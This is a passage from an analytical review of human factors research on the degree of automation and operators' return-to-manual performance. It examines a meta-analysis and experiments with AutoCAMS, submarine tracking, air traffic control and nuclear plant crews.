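−2 / √(3 × 2) = −2 / √6 = −.82

This return-to-manual tau compares only the three aided groups, so a negative value cannot show that any aid left its users worse off than people who worked by hand throughout. The routine tau for the same experiment is +.91, which fits a ranking of four groups, with the manual group at the bottom, the two lesser aids tied above it and action implementation at the top (5 / √(6 × 5)). The routine tau therefore also includes the benefit of having any aid at all.

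### The nine values

Mica Endsley, David Kaber and their colleagues ran four of the nine experiments. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) argued that medium automation best preserves situation awareness and the ability to take over. Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested only 30 participants in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied remotely operated robots. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied both the level of automation and control that shifts between person and machine over time.

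Lorenz's team ran two of the experiments and reported the second in *Varying types and levels of automation in the support of dynamic fault management* (2002). Manzey's laboratory ran two more, the comparison of three aids and an experiment on sleep loss (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011). In the ninth, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested air traffic controllers.

| Experiment | Year | Tau for return-to-manual performance |
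|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey | 2011 | −1 |
| Endsley and Kiris | 1995 | −.837 |
| Manzey and colleagues | 2012 | −.816 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley | 2000 | −.408 |
| Lorenz and colleagues, spaceflight micro-world | 2002 | −.333 |
| Kaber and Endsley | 2004 | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 2005 | 0 |
| Endsley and Kaber | 1999 | +.025 |
| Lorenz and colleagues, types and levels of automation | 2002 | +.333 |
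| **Mean** | | **−.337** |

Five of the values are negative, three are zero or close to it, and one is positive. Onnasch and colleagues count the negative and near-zero values in their written summary but do not mention the positive one.

The overall tau is the plain mean of these values, −.34 (p = .03). The mean for routine performance is further from zero, at +.51 over 16 experiments (p < .001). For situation awareness it is −.29 over 11 experiments (p = .04). Onnasch and colleagues say that these results "fairly conclusively" confirm the trade-off. The routine-performance results support that wording, but it is too strong for the failure results.

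The p-value of .03 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test on the same nine values gives about .06. The one-tailed test is defensible because the hypothesis predicts a direction, but Lorenz and colleagues had already argued that more automation could help people recover. Leaving out any one of the three experiments with the most negative values raises even the one-tailed p to about .07. The test also assumes that the nine values are independent, although three research teams produced eight of them.

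Onnasch and colleagues also compare routine and return-to-manual performance within each experiment. Their table gives both values for eight experiments (their text says nine), and in seven of these tau is higher for routine performance. In the remaining one, with the air traffic controllers, both are zero. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because tau can be higher for routine performance even when more automation also improves return-to-manual performance. One of the seven, the second experiment by Lorenz's team, has values of +.82 and +.33, so people did better with more automated aids both while the aids worked and after they failed.

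Situation awareness is an uncertain explanation for the poor recoveries. Onnasch and colleagues combined direct tests of what people knew with indirect signs, such as commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. Someone who makes such an error may have poor situation awareness, but may also have looked at the right gauges and trusted the aid anyway. Three of the experiments with clearly negative values for recovery also have clearly negative values for situation awareness, but in the sleep-loss experiment tau is −1 for recovery and zero for situation awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance, but this does not establish that losing awareness makes people recover badly from losing an aid.

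### The boundary between understanding and acting

Onnasch and colleagues next looked for features that might make the trade-off stronger. The number of simultaneous tasks, the type of display and the participants' expertise made no visible difference, though with so few experiments only a large difference would have shown. The one feature that stood out was whether an experiment had compared aids that help people understand a situation with aids that also help them choose or carry out an action. In AutoCAMS, this is the difference between diagnosis support and action advice.

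Six of the 18 experiments crossed that line. For these, Onnasch and colleagues report a tau of +.68 for routine performance (the values in their table average +.74) and −.90 for return to manual. They conclude that people become much more vulnerable to failures once an aid chooses what to do for them. They attribute this to the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who works out each response should therefore know the system better than one who reads the response from a list.

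Only two of the six experiments have a tau for return-to-manual performance: Manzey and colleagues' comparison of three aids, at −.816, and the sleep-loss experiment, at −1. Their mean is −.91, which matches the reported −.90 apart from rounding. Both experiments used engineering students and the same simulator in the same laboratory, and two of the meta-analysis's four authors had worked on both.

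Neither experiment shows that recovery worsens at the proposed boundary between diagnosis support and action advice. In the comparison of three aids, Onnasch and colleagues coded those two levels as tied, and recovery was worse only with action implementation, one step later. The sleep-loss experiment compared diagnosis support with action implementation and had no action-advice group, so the difference it found could have arisen at either step.

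Students with action advice read the steps from a list, yet they recovered as well as students who had to work out the steps themselves. The generation effect predicts that they would recover worse. Both groups carried out the steps by hand. Together, the two experiments suggest that recovery is worse when an aid takes over the actions, but give no sign that it is worse when the aid only recommends them.

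The boundary between aids that give information and aids that recommend a response has better support when the aid is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. Pilots given wrong information made worse decisions than pilots without an aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in simulated military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a single best option.

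These results concern a different problem, because the pilots still had their aid and followed it even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it. A specific recommendation may be harder to resist than a diagnosis. If so, commission errors would increase when an aid moves from diagnosis to recommendation, but it doesn't follow that people who have been getting recommendations are worse at the task once the recommendations stop.

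The boundary also affects the advice to designers. In 2012 Manzey and Onnasch recommended medium automation as a compromise. Two years later, with Wickens and Li, they doubted that any such recipe works, because each additional step seemed to add some risk. They recommended keeping operators at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever return-to-manual performance is a serious concern. The AutoCAMS results give some support to the advice about carrying out actions. The claim that each additional step adds risk lacks such support, because tau cannot distinguish a steady decline from a level line with one drop at the end, and the comparison of three aids looks like the latter.

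### Counting significant results

Giving ranks only for significant differences is a form of vote counting, and it discards most of what an experiment measured. Suppose two experiments each compare a less automated aid with a more automated one. In the first, users of the more automated aid take 5 seconds longer to find a fault after losing the aid (p = .04). In the second, they take 40 seconds longer (p = .06). The first experiment gets a tau of −1 and the second gets zero, although most designers would worry more about the second.

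Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that this coding is coarse and may have led them to underestimate trends. Underestimation is likely where small experiments missed real effects, because each missed effect is coded as a tie. But the method can also exaggerate trends. An experiment with two conditions can only produce −1, 0 or +1, so a single significant difference gives it the most extreme value possible. For this reason, the sleep-loss experiment, with 32 participants and two aids, had the largest influence of the nine. The mean also gives every experiment the same weight, whatever its size.

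Null results can also be lost when an experiment's measures are combined. Of Manzey and colleagues' three return-to-manual measures, only oxygen control showed an effect of the degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues merged the rankings from experiments with several measures into one. If they averaged the rankings, the two measures without an effect would give every aid the middle rank of 2, and oxygen control would give ranks of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The averages would be 2.17, 2.17 and 1.67. The first two aids would still tie for the top rank and action implementation would still be last, so tau would still be −.82, even with ten more measures that showed no effect.

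The lack of effect sizes matters most when designers use the trade-off to make decisions. To multiply the harm from a failure by its probability, a designer needs to know the harm in seconds of delay or faults missed, and a mean tau of −.34 cannot be converted into either. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also question the ranking method and point out that few of the 18 experiments tested professionals doing familiar work. Of the nine with return-to-manual data, only Metzger and Parasuraman's did, and its tau is zero.

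### Later meta-analyses

More recent meta-analyses have mostly pooled other outcomes, so they do little to make the estimate of −.34 more certain. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of drivers' workload, gaze and other activities while the automation was running. These may affect how well a driver takes over, but do not measure it. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration continually updated with new experiments, compares performance with and without collaboration. Its authors state that their estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention.

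A re-analysis of the original nine experiments would probably be more useful than another count. Researchers who still have the raw data could calculate each group's change from before the aid to after it, with a confidence interval, and weight the experiments accordingly. This would still leave out partial failures, because the aid broke down completely in all nine experiments, whereas many workplaces have several aids at once. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested two aids together in simulated air traffic control, one that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and another that was more automated. It concluded that having both could help when only the more automated aid fails, because people can fall back on the highlighting, but could do harm when the highlighting fails too.

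It is also unclear how far the trade-off extends beyond this kind of work. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that researchers have established it only with trained operators in narrow domains, and that nobody yet knows whether it holds for the general public using generative AI. Some of those operators had little training, such as Manzey and colleagues' students, who trained for a single day.

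## Submarine tracking after the aid is removed

The claim that recovery gets much worse once an aid chooses actions for people rests on two experiments with the same simulator. Shayne Loft's laboratory at the University of Western Australia has tested both aids that choose actions and aids that don't in a different task, simulated submarine track management.

Participants watch a display of contacts, the vessels around their own submarine. They track each contact's location and heading to work out what kind of vessel it is, mark the point where it comes closest to the submarine, and dive when necessary. Unlike in AutoCAMS, where a mistake with one subsystem can disturb the others, a mistake about one contact does not affect the rest. The submarine task also has no equivalent of keeping the oxygen level steady by hand during a repair.

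### An aid that left the decisions to the participant

*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with an aid that helped participants gather and analyse information but made no decisions. Some participants had the aid continuously, some switched it on and off themselves, and some had an aid that switched on and off automatically with the task load. The researchers compared each arrangement with unaided work.

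Continuous use of the aid improved performance most clearly and lowered workload. Letting participants control the aid helped moderately, and tying it to task load did not help. All three arrangements reduced situation awareness, but none led to a significant deficit when participants returned to manual work.

This combination does not fit well with the usual explanation of the routine-failure trade-off, in which people recover badly because they have lost track of the situation. These participants had partly lost track of it and still recovered. One possible reason is that the contacts stay on the display. A participant who has not been following a vessel can look at it again and regain most of the information they need, which is easy if there is time before the next decision. Bainbridge's process operators could not do this because the plant kept changing while they tried to understand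 it.

The lost awareness did reduce performance, but while the aid was still working. Participants with any of the three arrangements did worse on another task that the aid did not support and that needed much of the same information. People using the aid have to collect information that they would already have if they had followed the contacts' movements to classify them by hand. A test that only removes the aid and measures the task it used to support would not detect this effect.

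The two part-time arrangements cannot show whether regular spells of manual work protect people against the effects of losing an aid, because continuous use produced no measurable deficit for those spells to prevent. They do suggest that manual spells are not enough to preserve situation awareness.

### An aid that recommended the decision

In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (published online in 2019), Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues had undergraduates work without an aid, with a low degree of automation that gathered and analysed information, or with a high degree that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the aid either disappeared unexpectedly or began to give incorrect advice.

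The high aid improved performance and lowered workload compared with both the low aid and no aid. The low aid brought only a moderate improvement and reduced situation awareness. Both aids worsened performance on the unsupported task by about the same amount. Participants who had used either aid managed to return to manual work when they knew it was gone. Those with the high aid also coped when its advice was wrong.

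The aid that made recommendations gave larger benefits than the aid that only provided information, and recovery after its removal was no worse. If recovery fell sharply between information and recommendation, this experiment should have shown it. The AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, run in a different laboratory with a quite different task, also found no drop at this step. Students who had received action advice recovered as well as students who had received only a diagnosis.

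The agreement is not exact, however, because the two tasks separate diagnosis from action to different degrees. In AutoCAMS, knowing that a valve is leaking is separate from knowing what to do about it, whereas in a classification task, deciding what a vessel is and deciding what to enter are nearly the same thing. A recommendation to classify a contact as a merchant ship is in effect a diagnosis. The submarine aid with the high degree of automation may therefore resemble AutoCAMS's diagnosis support more than its action advice, although the usual four-stage scheme would place it higher.

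The experiment is good evidence that people can resume making a judgement that an aid has been making for them, but weaker evidence about aids that recommend a course of action. With those aids, the operator may stop thinking about why one response suits the situation better than another.

### Noticing the failure and doing the task

In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2021), Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues compared a group whose aid recommended actions, a group whose aid carried them out, and a group with no aid. Late in the task, the first aid gave incorrect classification advice and the second made incorrect classifications.

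The aid that carried out actions performed its part of the task perfectly until the failure. Compared with having no aid, it lowered workload and did not measurably harm situation awareness, performance on the unsupported task or return-to-manual performance. The aid that only recommended actions also improved performance and lowered workload, but it made participants worse at the unsupported task. Handling each recommendation may have taken attention that the more automated aid left free, as repair work seems to have done in Lorenz and colleagues' spacecraft experiment.

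Participants whose aid acted for them were less likely to notice when it went wrong. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than participants who had never had an aid.

These two results and the good return-to-manual performance are compatible, because a person has to notice that an aid has failed before taking over from it. Suppose that everyone can classify 90 per cent of contacts correctly by hand, but that 80 per cent of people notice a failure of the recommending aid and only 50 per cent notice a failure of the acting one. If everyone who fails to notice leaves the wrong classification in place, the shares of contacts classified correctly after the failure are:

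Recommending aid: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Acting aid: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45

These invented figures show how two groups with identical manual skill can differ by 27 percentage points. An alarm that reported the failure would eliminate this gap, but more practice at classification would hardly narrow it.

The sharpest drop in performance in the submarine studies was that participants were worse at noticing the aid's errors when it entered classifications itself than when it only recommended them. Participants at least see a recommendation before they act on it. When the aid enters the classification, they have to go looking for an error, and after a long run of correct entries they have little reason to do so.

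Manzey and colleagues' students, by contrast, knew that their aid was gone and still controlled the oxygen less well. The submarine studies do not contradict this, because submarine tracking has no comparable hands-on control task. Entering a classification is quick and needs little skill once the participant knows the answer, so people lose almost no practice when an aid enters it for them.

### Newer experiments with aircraft

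The laboratory's more recent tests of these ideas use simulated air traffic control, where participants have to spot pairs of aircraft that will come too close and move one of them. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) mainly aimed to use operators' fatigue, workload and trust to predict recovery. They gave 204 students one of two aids. The lower aid highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including some that would pass safely, and left the participant to judge and act. The higher aid resolved conflicts itself. Participants worked with their aid for three half-hour scenarios, in which it dealt correctly with 24 conflicts and missed six.

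This time the more automated aid did slow its users, who took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed (d = 0.46, just under half a standard deviation). With 102 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for d runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the effect is much better established than the AutoCAMS difference. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved (p = .14).

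The 12.1 seconds include both noticing a missed conflict and resolving it. The display still showed the aid as active when it failed, so participants had to discover each missed conflict themselves. Resolving a conflict takes only a few clicks, so much of the delay probably came before participants realised they had to act.

Some of the difference in speed may also reflect caution. Users of the lower aid intervened more often in pairs of aircraft that were not going to conflict (d = 0.63). They had been making every intervention themselves and may have become more willing to act on a suspicion, which would make them faster without improving their judgement. But the lower aid also highlighted those pairs, so the highlighting alone could have caused the extra false alarms. The experiment had no manual control group, so the 12.1 seconds is only a difference between the two aids.

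A companion experiment from the same year produced nearly the opposite result for noticing failures. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* used similar aids with 192 participants, but the automation failed only once. The share of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher among those whose highlighting failed than among those who had only the higher aid and lost it. The share was 15 points higher when people had both aids and both failed. When people had both and only the higher aid failed, they found the conflict 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the higher aid alone, and the share who missed it was 8 points lower.

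This is probably because highlighting guides where people look. Participants with the lower aid had apparently stopped searching among aircraft that were not highlighted, where the missed conflict was. People with both aids depended less on highlighting because the other aid resolved conflicts for them. When both aids failed, they missed the conflict less often than people who had only highlighting and lost it. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the aids failed six times, so participants could learn that an aircraft without a highlight was not necessarily safe.

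Ranking the aids by degree of automation would not have predicted this result. An aid that leaves every decision to the operator can still be more dangerous to lose than a more automated one if it controls what the operator looks at and fails without alerting them.

Some of the laboratory's other recent work has moved away from removing aids. In the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), 73 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 150 missions. The researchers examined how accurately the students used an aid that revealed more or less information. The experiment concerns wrong advice and provides little evidence about how people would choose once the advice stopped.

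### How much there was to lose

The submarine studies found little loss of manual performance, but their design may have made a loss unlikely. Undergraduates can learn the task well enough for an experiment, and skills learned quickly tend to level off quickly. If participants are already close to their best when they receive the aid, missing further practice makes little difference, and a laboratory session leaves hardly any time for forgetting.

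A null result is therefore reassuring only if the manual group kept improving throughout and the aided participants still matched it afterwards.

Even beginners in a study may do a lot of manual work before they get an aid. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students judged 560 pairs of aircraft in a separate hour-long task and then worked through a 30-minute scenario by hand before receiving their aids. This is a sensible way to make sure that people can do the job, but it also means they have already done some of the early learning that an aid might have prevented.

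Both the submarine participants and experienced operators had stopped improving, but I would not put much weight on this as a reason to think the submarine results apply to operators better than results from students who are still learning. A person who reaches their best at a simple task after a short training has far less to forget than one who took years to master a complicated task.

The laboratory has access to expert track managers. *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance* included them as well as students, although it studied uncertainty about contacts' locations rather than the loss of an aid. Giving such experts an aid and then removing it would test whether the students recovered because the skill was robust or because they had so little of it to lose.

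## Nuclear plant operators and the dispute over what counts as an automation failure

The students in the AutoCAMS and submarine experiments had only recently learned their tasks. Nuclear plant operators train for years, hold licences and work in crews, so an aid may affect them differently. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the routine-failure trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and the plant's behaviour. More automation did not measurably worsen the crews' handling of a failure. Critics replied that the automation in the study had never failed, and the two sides have since argued about what counts as an automation failure.

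### The stuck valve

The aid was a computerised procedure system, which helps a crew work through the steps of an operating procedure. Eight three-person crews each worked under one manual condition and three with increasing degrees of automation, in random order.

Skraaning and Jamieson describe the scenario in a 2024 rejoinder to their critics. For about half an hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that every relief valve closed again. One pilot valve failed, which left its relief valve stuck open. The aid could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The right response was to close a block valve coupled to the stuck relief valve.

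A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or a tripped cooling pump, then activated the relief system. Unless the crew closed the block valve quickly, the temperature would fall rapidly and the plant would lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief system again and gave the crew the same problem a third time. The scenario had four versions, each with a different stuck valve and a different disturbance. The experimenters randomly assigned these versions to the degrees of automation.

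The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The researchers measured it with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), which operators filled in after the scenario. Operators rated from 1 to 6 how important various process parameters had been to the way events developed, and the researchers scored each rating by whether it agreed with plant experts' judgement.

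The operators' own opinions went the other way. With more automation they reported more difficulty of the kind that comes from being out of the loop, and poorer cooperation with the aid. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation, date what appears to be the same experiment to 2002 and give these statistics:

| Measure | Change with more automation | F(3,63) | Share of variation |
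|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Better | 2.68 | 11% |
| Out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worse | 5.12 | 20% |
| Cooperation with the aid | Worse | 14.69 | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the F values as 3F / (3F + 63). It shows the share of variation associated with the degree of automation after removing stable differences between operators. Skraaning and Jamieson report a higher figure for awareness, 30 per cent, but that appears to describe only the straight-line trend across the four conditions (p = .01). The overall test for awareness was borderline (p = .05). By the measure in the last column, the degree of automation accounted for more of the variation in operators' complaints than in their awareness.

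All three results are probably less certain than the tests imply. The 63 degrees of freedom in the F ratios correspond to counting the 22 operators separately, although they worked in eight crews. Crewmates experience the same events and talk about them, so their answers are not independent.

### The reply from the authors of the meta-analysis

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four authors had worked on the meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning were challenging.

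Critics mainly object that a valve failed while the aid kept working. They argue that in a proper test, the aid would have to disappear, suggest wrong steps or leave the crew uninformed about a critical state of the relief system. If an aid helps people manage faults and keeps working, more automation of that kind might well improve fault management.

This objection succeeds for return-to-manual performance. The aid did stop at the stuck valve, so crews could get no further with the procedure by relying on it. But they then had to find and close a block valve, and nothing in the description of the scenario suggests that the aid normally did that for them. They were therefore solving a new problem rather than resuming a task the aid had been doing.

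The design also could not detect some of the harms an aid might cause. Each crew worked at each degree of automation for a single scenario, which is too short for skill loss or missed practice to show in licensed operators. The experiment could test only whether a crew pays less attention to the plant while using an aid. That is one explanation of the trade-off, and the null result is some evidence against it, but a crew that had worked with the aid for five years might behave quite differently.

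Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit of automation with the harm when it fails. An experiment can still test whether more automation makes failures worse without measuring how much it helps beforehand. But measuring routine performance would have shown whether the aid changed the crews' work enough for anyone to expect harm when it failed. If the highest degree of automation had made routine work much faster, a finding of no harm after a failure would be more informative.

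An earlier experiment in a French simulator, which Jamieson and Skraaning describe in the same presentation, did have such a measure. Automated procedures made routine performance more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014), and the experiment found no effect of the degree of automation on failure performance, awareness or workload. However, the degrees of freedom imply only six participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a large harmful effect. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants as licensed operators on one slide and as mostly engineers on another. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the aid.

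The objection to the awareness measure has two parts, and the second is stronger. Wickens and colleagues say that IPAQ partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. That could make the measure less precise, but it would not explain a trend across the four conditions, because the same operators answered under all of them and their general knowledge would not have changed with the aid. The second part is that an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed, and someone taking over needs the latter kind of knowledge.

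Skraaning and Jamieson reply that no awareness measure has been adequately validated for process control. They explain that IPAQ was developed from an eye-tracking method that recorded whether operators looked at the important parts of the displays. In two studies, scores from the eye-tracking method correlated moderately with those from the more conventional method of interrupting the scenario to question operators. This supports the eye-tracking method but not necessarily IPAQ, which replaced the tracking with ratings made afterwards. The result is best read as evidence that crews with more automation agreed more with experts about what had mattered, and as only weak evidence of what they knew when the valve stuck.

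Wickens and colleagues also complain that Jamieson and Skraaning played down the operators' ratings, which fitted the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning reply in their rejoinder that the ratings might come from unfamiliarity with new automation, dislike of it, or the operators' sense of what the experimenters wanted. All of these are possible, and people can find an aid awkward and still cope when something breaks, as these crews apparently did. Yet the ratings are the clearest effect in the experiment, and a designer would want to know why experienced operators found the more automated versions harder to work with. The ratings don't measure performance after a failure, but they are a reason to check in later experiments whether more automation makes it worse.

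The last objection is that the experiment used few crews. With eight crews, a comparison between two degrees of automation has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences for individual crews. If the aid's effect on response time varied between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the average delay would have to be about 70 seconds for the experiment to have that chance of detecting it. Most plant managers would care about much shorter delays.

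Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall*, conceded that statistical power may have been weak for response time and task performance. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and still found no significant effect (p = .78 for response time and p = .70 for task performance), with a stated power of .94. This is a real improvement, and critics who repeat the sample-size objection ought to address it. But power always refers to an effect of a particular size, and a high p-value does not show that an effect is too small to matter. To show that, the researchers would have to specify the shortest delay that would matter in a control room and show that the data rule out a delay that long.

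### What each side counts as a failure

Jamieson and Skraaning questioned the definition of automation failure rather than accept that their valve was the wrong kind of failure and run another experiment. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), they reviewed three aviation events and argued that human factors researchers define the term either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition covers only a sudden loss of an automatic function. The broad one, which Sebok and Wickens proposed in 2017, covers any automation behaviour the operator does not expect.

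Their alternative sorts failures by mechanism. An elementary failure is the loss of an automatic function, for example in a power cut. A systemic failure arises from the way automation depends on the rest of the system: it receives false data from a sensor, operates in conditions it wasn't designed for, or hides a broken component by compensating for it. In an interaction breakdown, the design misleads the operator, for instance through a mode that the display does not show. The systemic category is useful for cases like the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the software worked as programmed but false sensor data led it to push the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled against it.

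The procedure system can illustrate where the two sides differ. In the first case, its screen goes blank halfway through the valve test, which everyone calls a failure of the aid. The crew must continue the procedure by hand, and how well they do so is a clear example of return-to-manual performance.

Suppose the aid reports that all the relief valves have closed when one is still open. Both sides also count this as an automation failure, though Skraaning and Jamieson would call it systemic if a position sensor was faulty and elementary if the aid itself malfunctioned. Here the crew must notice the error before they can respond to it.

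In the third case the valve sticks, and the aid correctly stops but has no step for dealing with the problem. Wickens and colleagues say that the aid has not failed. Skraaning and Jamieson count it as a systemic failure when automation works as intended but reaches the limits of its design. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) give this second view some support in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, where they hold that operators regard any loss of automated support as a failure, whatever its technical origin.

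The 2020 reply by Wickens and colleagues fits awkwardly with the definition that two of its four authors, Sebok and Wickens, gave in 2017. Under that definition, an aid that unexpectedly stopped at a stuck valve would have failed, at least the first time a crew saw it happen. But a wider definition does not make the experiment a test of what happens when an aid is taken away. Whatever we call the third case, it concerns whether working with an aid leaves people less able to deal with something the aid could never do. That question is important, and close to Bainbridge's point that operators have to step in when the process is already abnormal. Crews could do well in that case and still do badly when the aid's screen goes blank.

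The taxonomy is more useful as a criticism of what researchers have chosen to test. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of 164 studies of automated driving, in which Kanaan and Donmez matched 93 failure events to the taxonomy. About 88 per cent of the studies examined interaction breakdowns, and only two used systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez also corrected Skraaning and Jamieson, who had suggested that experimenters relied almost entirely on sudden, unexplained losses of function. Driving researchers concentrated nearly as narrowly on a different type of failure.

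### Endsley's criticism and the rejoinder

Mica Endsley, whose early experiments supplied several of the results in the meta-analysis, answered the 2023 article in a commentary. She agreed with Wickens and colleagues on four of their five points but disagreed about the valve, which she accepted as representative of many automation failures. So supporters of the trade-off do not all agree on what counts as an automation failure.

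Endsley objected that nobody had shown that the taxonomy's distinctions matter to the operator. If people respond the same way to an aid that has stopped working and to one with a bad sensor, experimenters gain little by separating them. Skraaning and Jamieson admit that they lack this evidence and say they are trying to collect it.

She also raised new doubts about the experiment. Every scenario contained a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews can hardly have been surprised. The rejoinder replies that crews still differed widely in whether they thought of the block valve, when they used it and how long they took. These differences show that the problem remained difficult, but not that it remained unexpected. A crew expecting a valve to stick may watch more carefully at every degree of automation than it would on an ordinary shift.

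The order of the four conditions was another concern, because eight crews could cover at most a third of the 24 possible orders. Skraaning and Jamieson are right that random ordering makes the statistical test legitimate, but it does not remove the effect of practice. With so few crews, some conditions may by chance have come late more often than others, and the extra noise makes a real difference harder to find.

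The rejoinder is more convincing on two other points. Endsley doubted the differences in awareness because the confidence intervals overlapped. When the same people go through every condition, such intervals include the stable differences between people, which the statistical test removes, so they can overlap even when the conditions clearly differ. She also suggested that the crews had no competing tasks, which would have left them free to follow the plant closely when the aid took over some of their work. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, the crews were monitoring the process and diagnosing several developing problems at once.

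More fundamentally, the two sides disagree about what kind of claim the trade-off is. Endsley treats it as probabilistic. More automation makes trouble more likely, but display design, training and competing tasks also affect the likelihood, so a few experiments without the effect would prove little. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, and say that its supporters must either demonstrate it in realistic settings or change the model. Endsley's version is more plausible but less helpful to a designer, who needs to know in advance which plants and aids will show the effect. If supporters mention the moderating factors only after an experiment has found no effect, the hypothesis predicts very little.

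### Whether results from students extend to experts

Endsley's evidence that experts are vulnerable comes largely from accidents. She classed 58 per cent of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents as involving people who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of an automated system, but not that a higher degree of automation makes this more likely, because they include no flights on which crews took over successfully and no comparable flights with less automation.

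Jamieson and Skraaning rely on a few experiments in what they call complex work settings, but these involved less expertise than the label suggests. In their own presentation, they note that the military personnel in one experiment, by Calhoun and colleagues, were not experts in the task, and that another experiment used futuristic scenarios. They also describe a 2009 study at Halden, the Norwegian site of their simulator, in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, had plant experts examine the 17 probable cases they found, and concluded that the expected drops in performance were absent. The study was exploratory and tested only one high degree of automation, so it does not show how the same operators would have performed with less automation.

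No one can yet attribute the Halden result to expertise either. The licensed crews had different training from Manzey and colleagues' students, but they also worked as a team, had a procedure to follow and faced a fault in the plant instead of the loss of an aid. Any of these differences could explain why one experiment found impaired performance and the other did not. In a crew of three, for example, the other two may notice what one operator misses, which would protect a crew of beginners too.

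Some nuclear research supports using students. *Novices as models of expert operators* concludes that students can stand in for experts in studies that look for workload problems in nuclear control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked findings from that line of work with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. But workload during a task is different from recovery after an aid fails. Skraaning and Jamieson report that two NRC researchers, Xing and Hughes Green, share the worry that simple laboratory tasks generally fail to predict how people perform with automation in complex plants.

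### A test that both sides could accept

Both sides want more experiments with professionals in realistic simulators, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the application of the trade-off to real workplaces an open issue. The two sides' objections to each other suggest most of the design for such an experiment. Licensed crews would carry out the same procedure by hand and with several degrees of automation, and researchers would measure routine performance first. The aid would then stop working in some scenarios and give wrong information in others, and in a third set a plant fault would push it beyond its limits. Reporting the three results separately would let each side apply its own definition of an automation failure and would answer Endsley's question of whether the type of failure changes how people respond.

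To measure awareness, the experiment would need to capture what operators know about the current state of the plant before the failure, not what they consider important afterwards. Eye tracking could help without interrupting the crew. The crew would also have to take over a step that the aid had been performing, since otherwise the experiment would again test fault handling in general.

The Halden group has begun to study systemic failures directly. A September 2023 meeting programme from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE, 2023) lists a report on how operators respond to these failures, and the programme for May 2025 (IFE, 2024) lists a second experiment. Slides by Skraaning, hosted by SINTEF (2024), describe the laboratory and an example scenario in which automation hides process failures, pursues its goals without detecting them and works against other automatic systems. This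 work addresses the shortage of systemic failures in the literature. But the compact laboratory tests operators individually, so it leaves out the crew, one of the main ways a real control room differs from a student at a desk.

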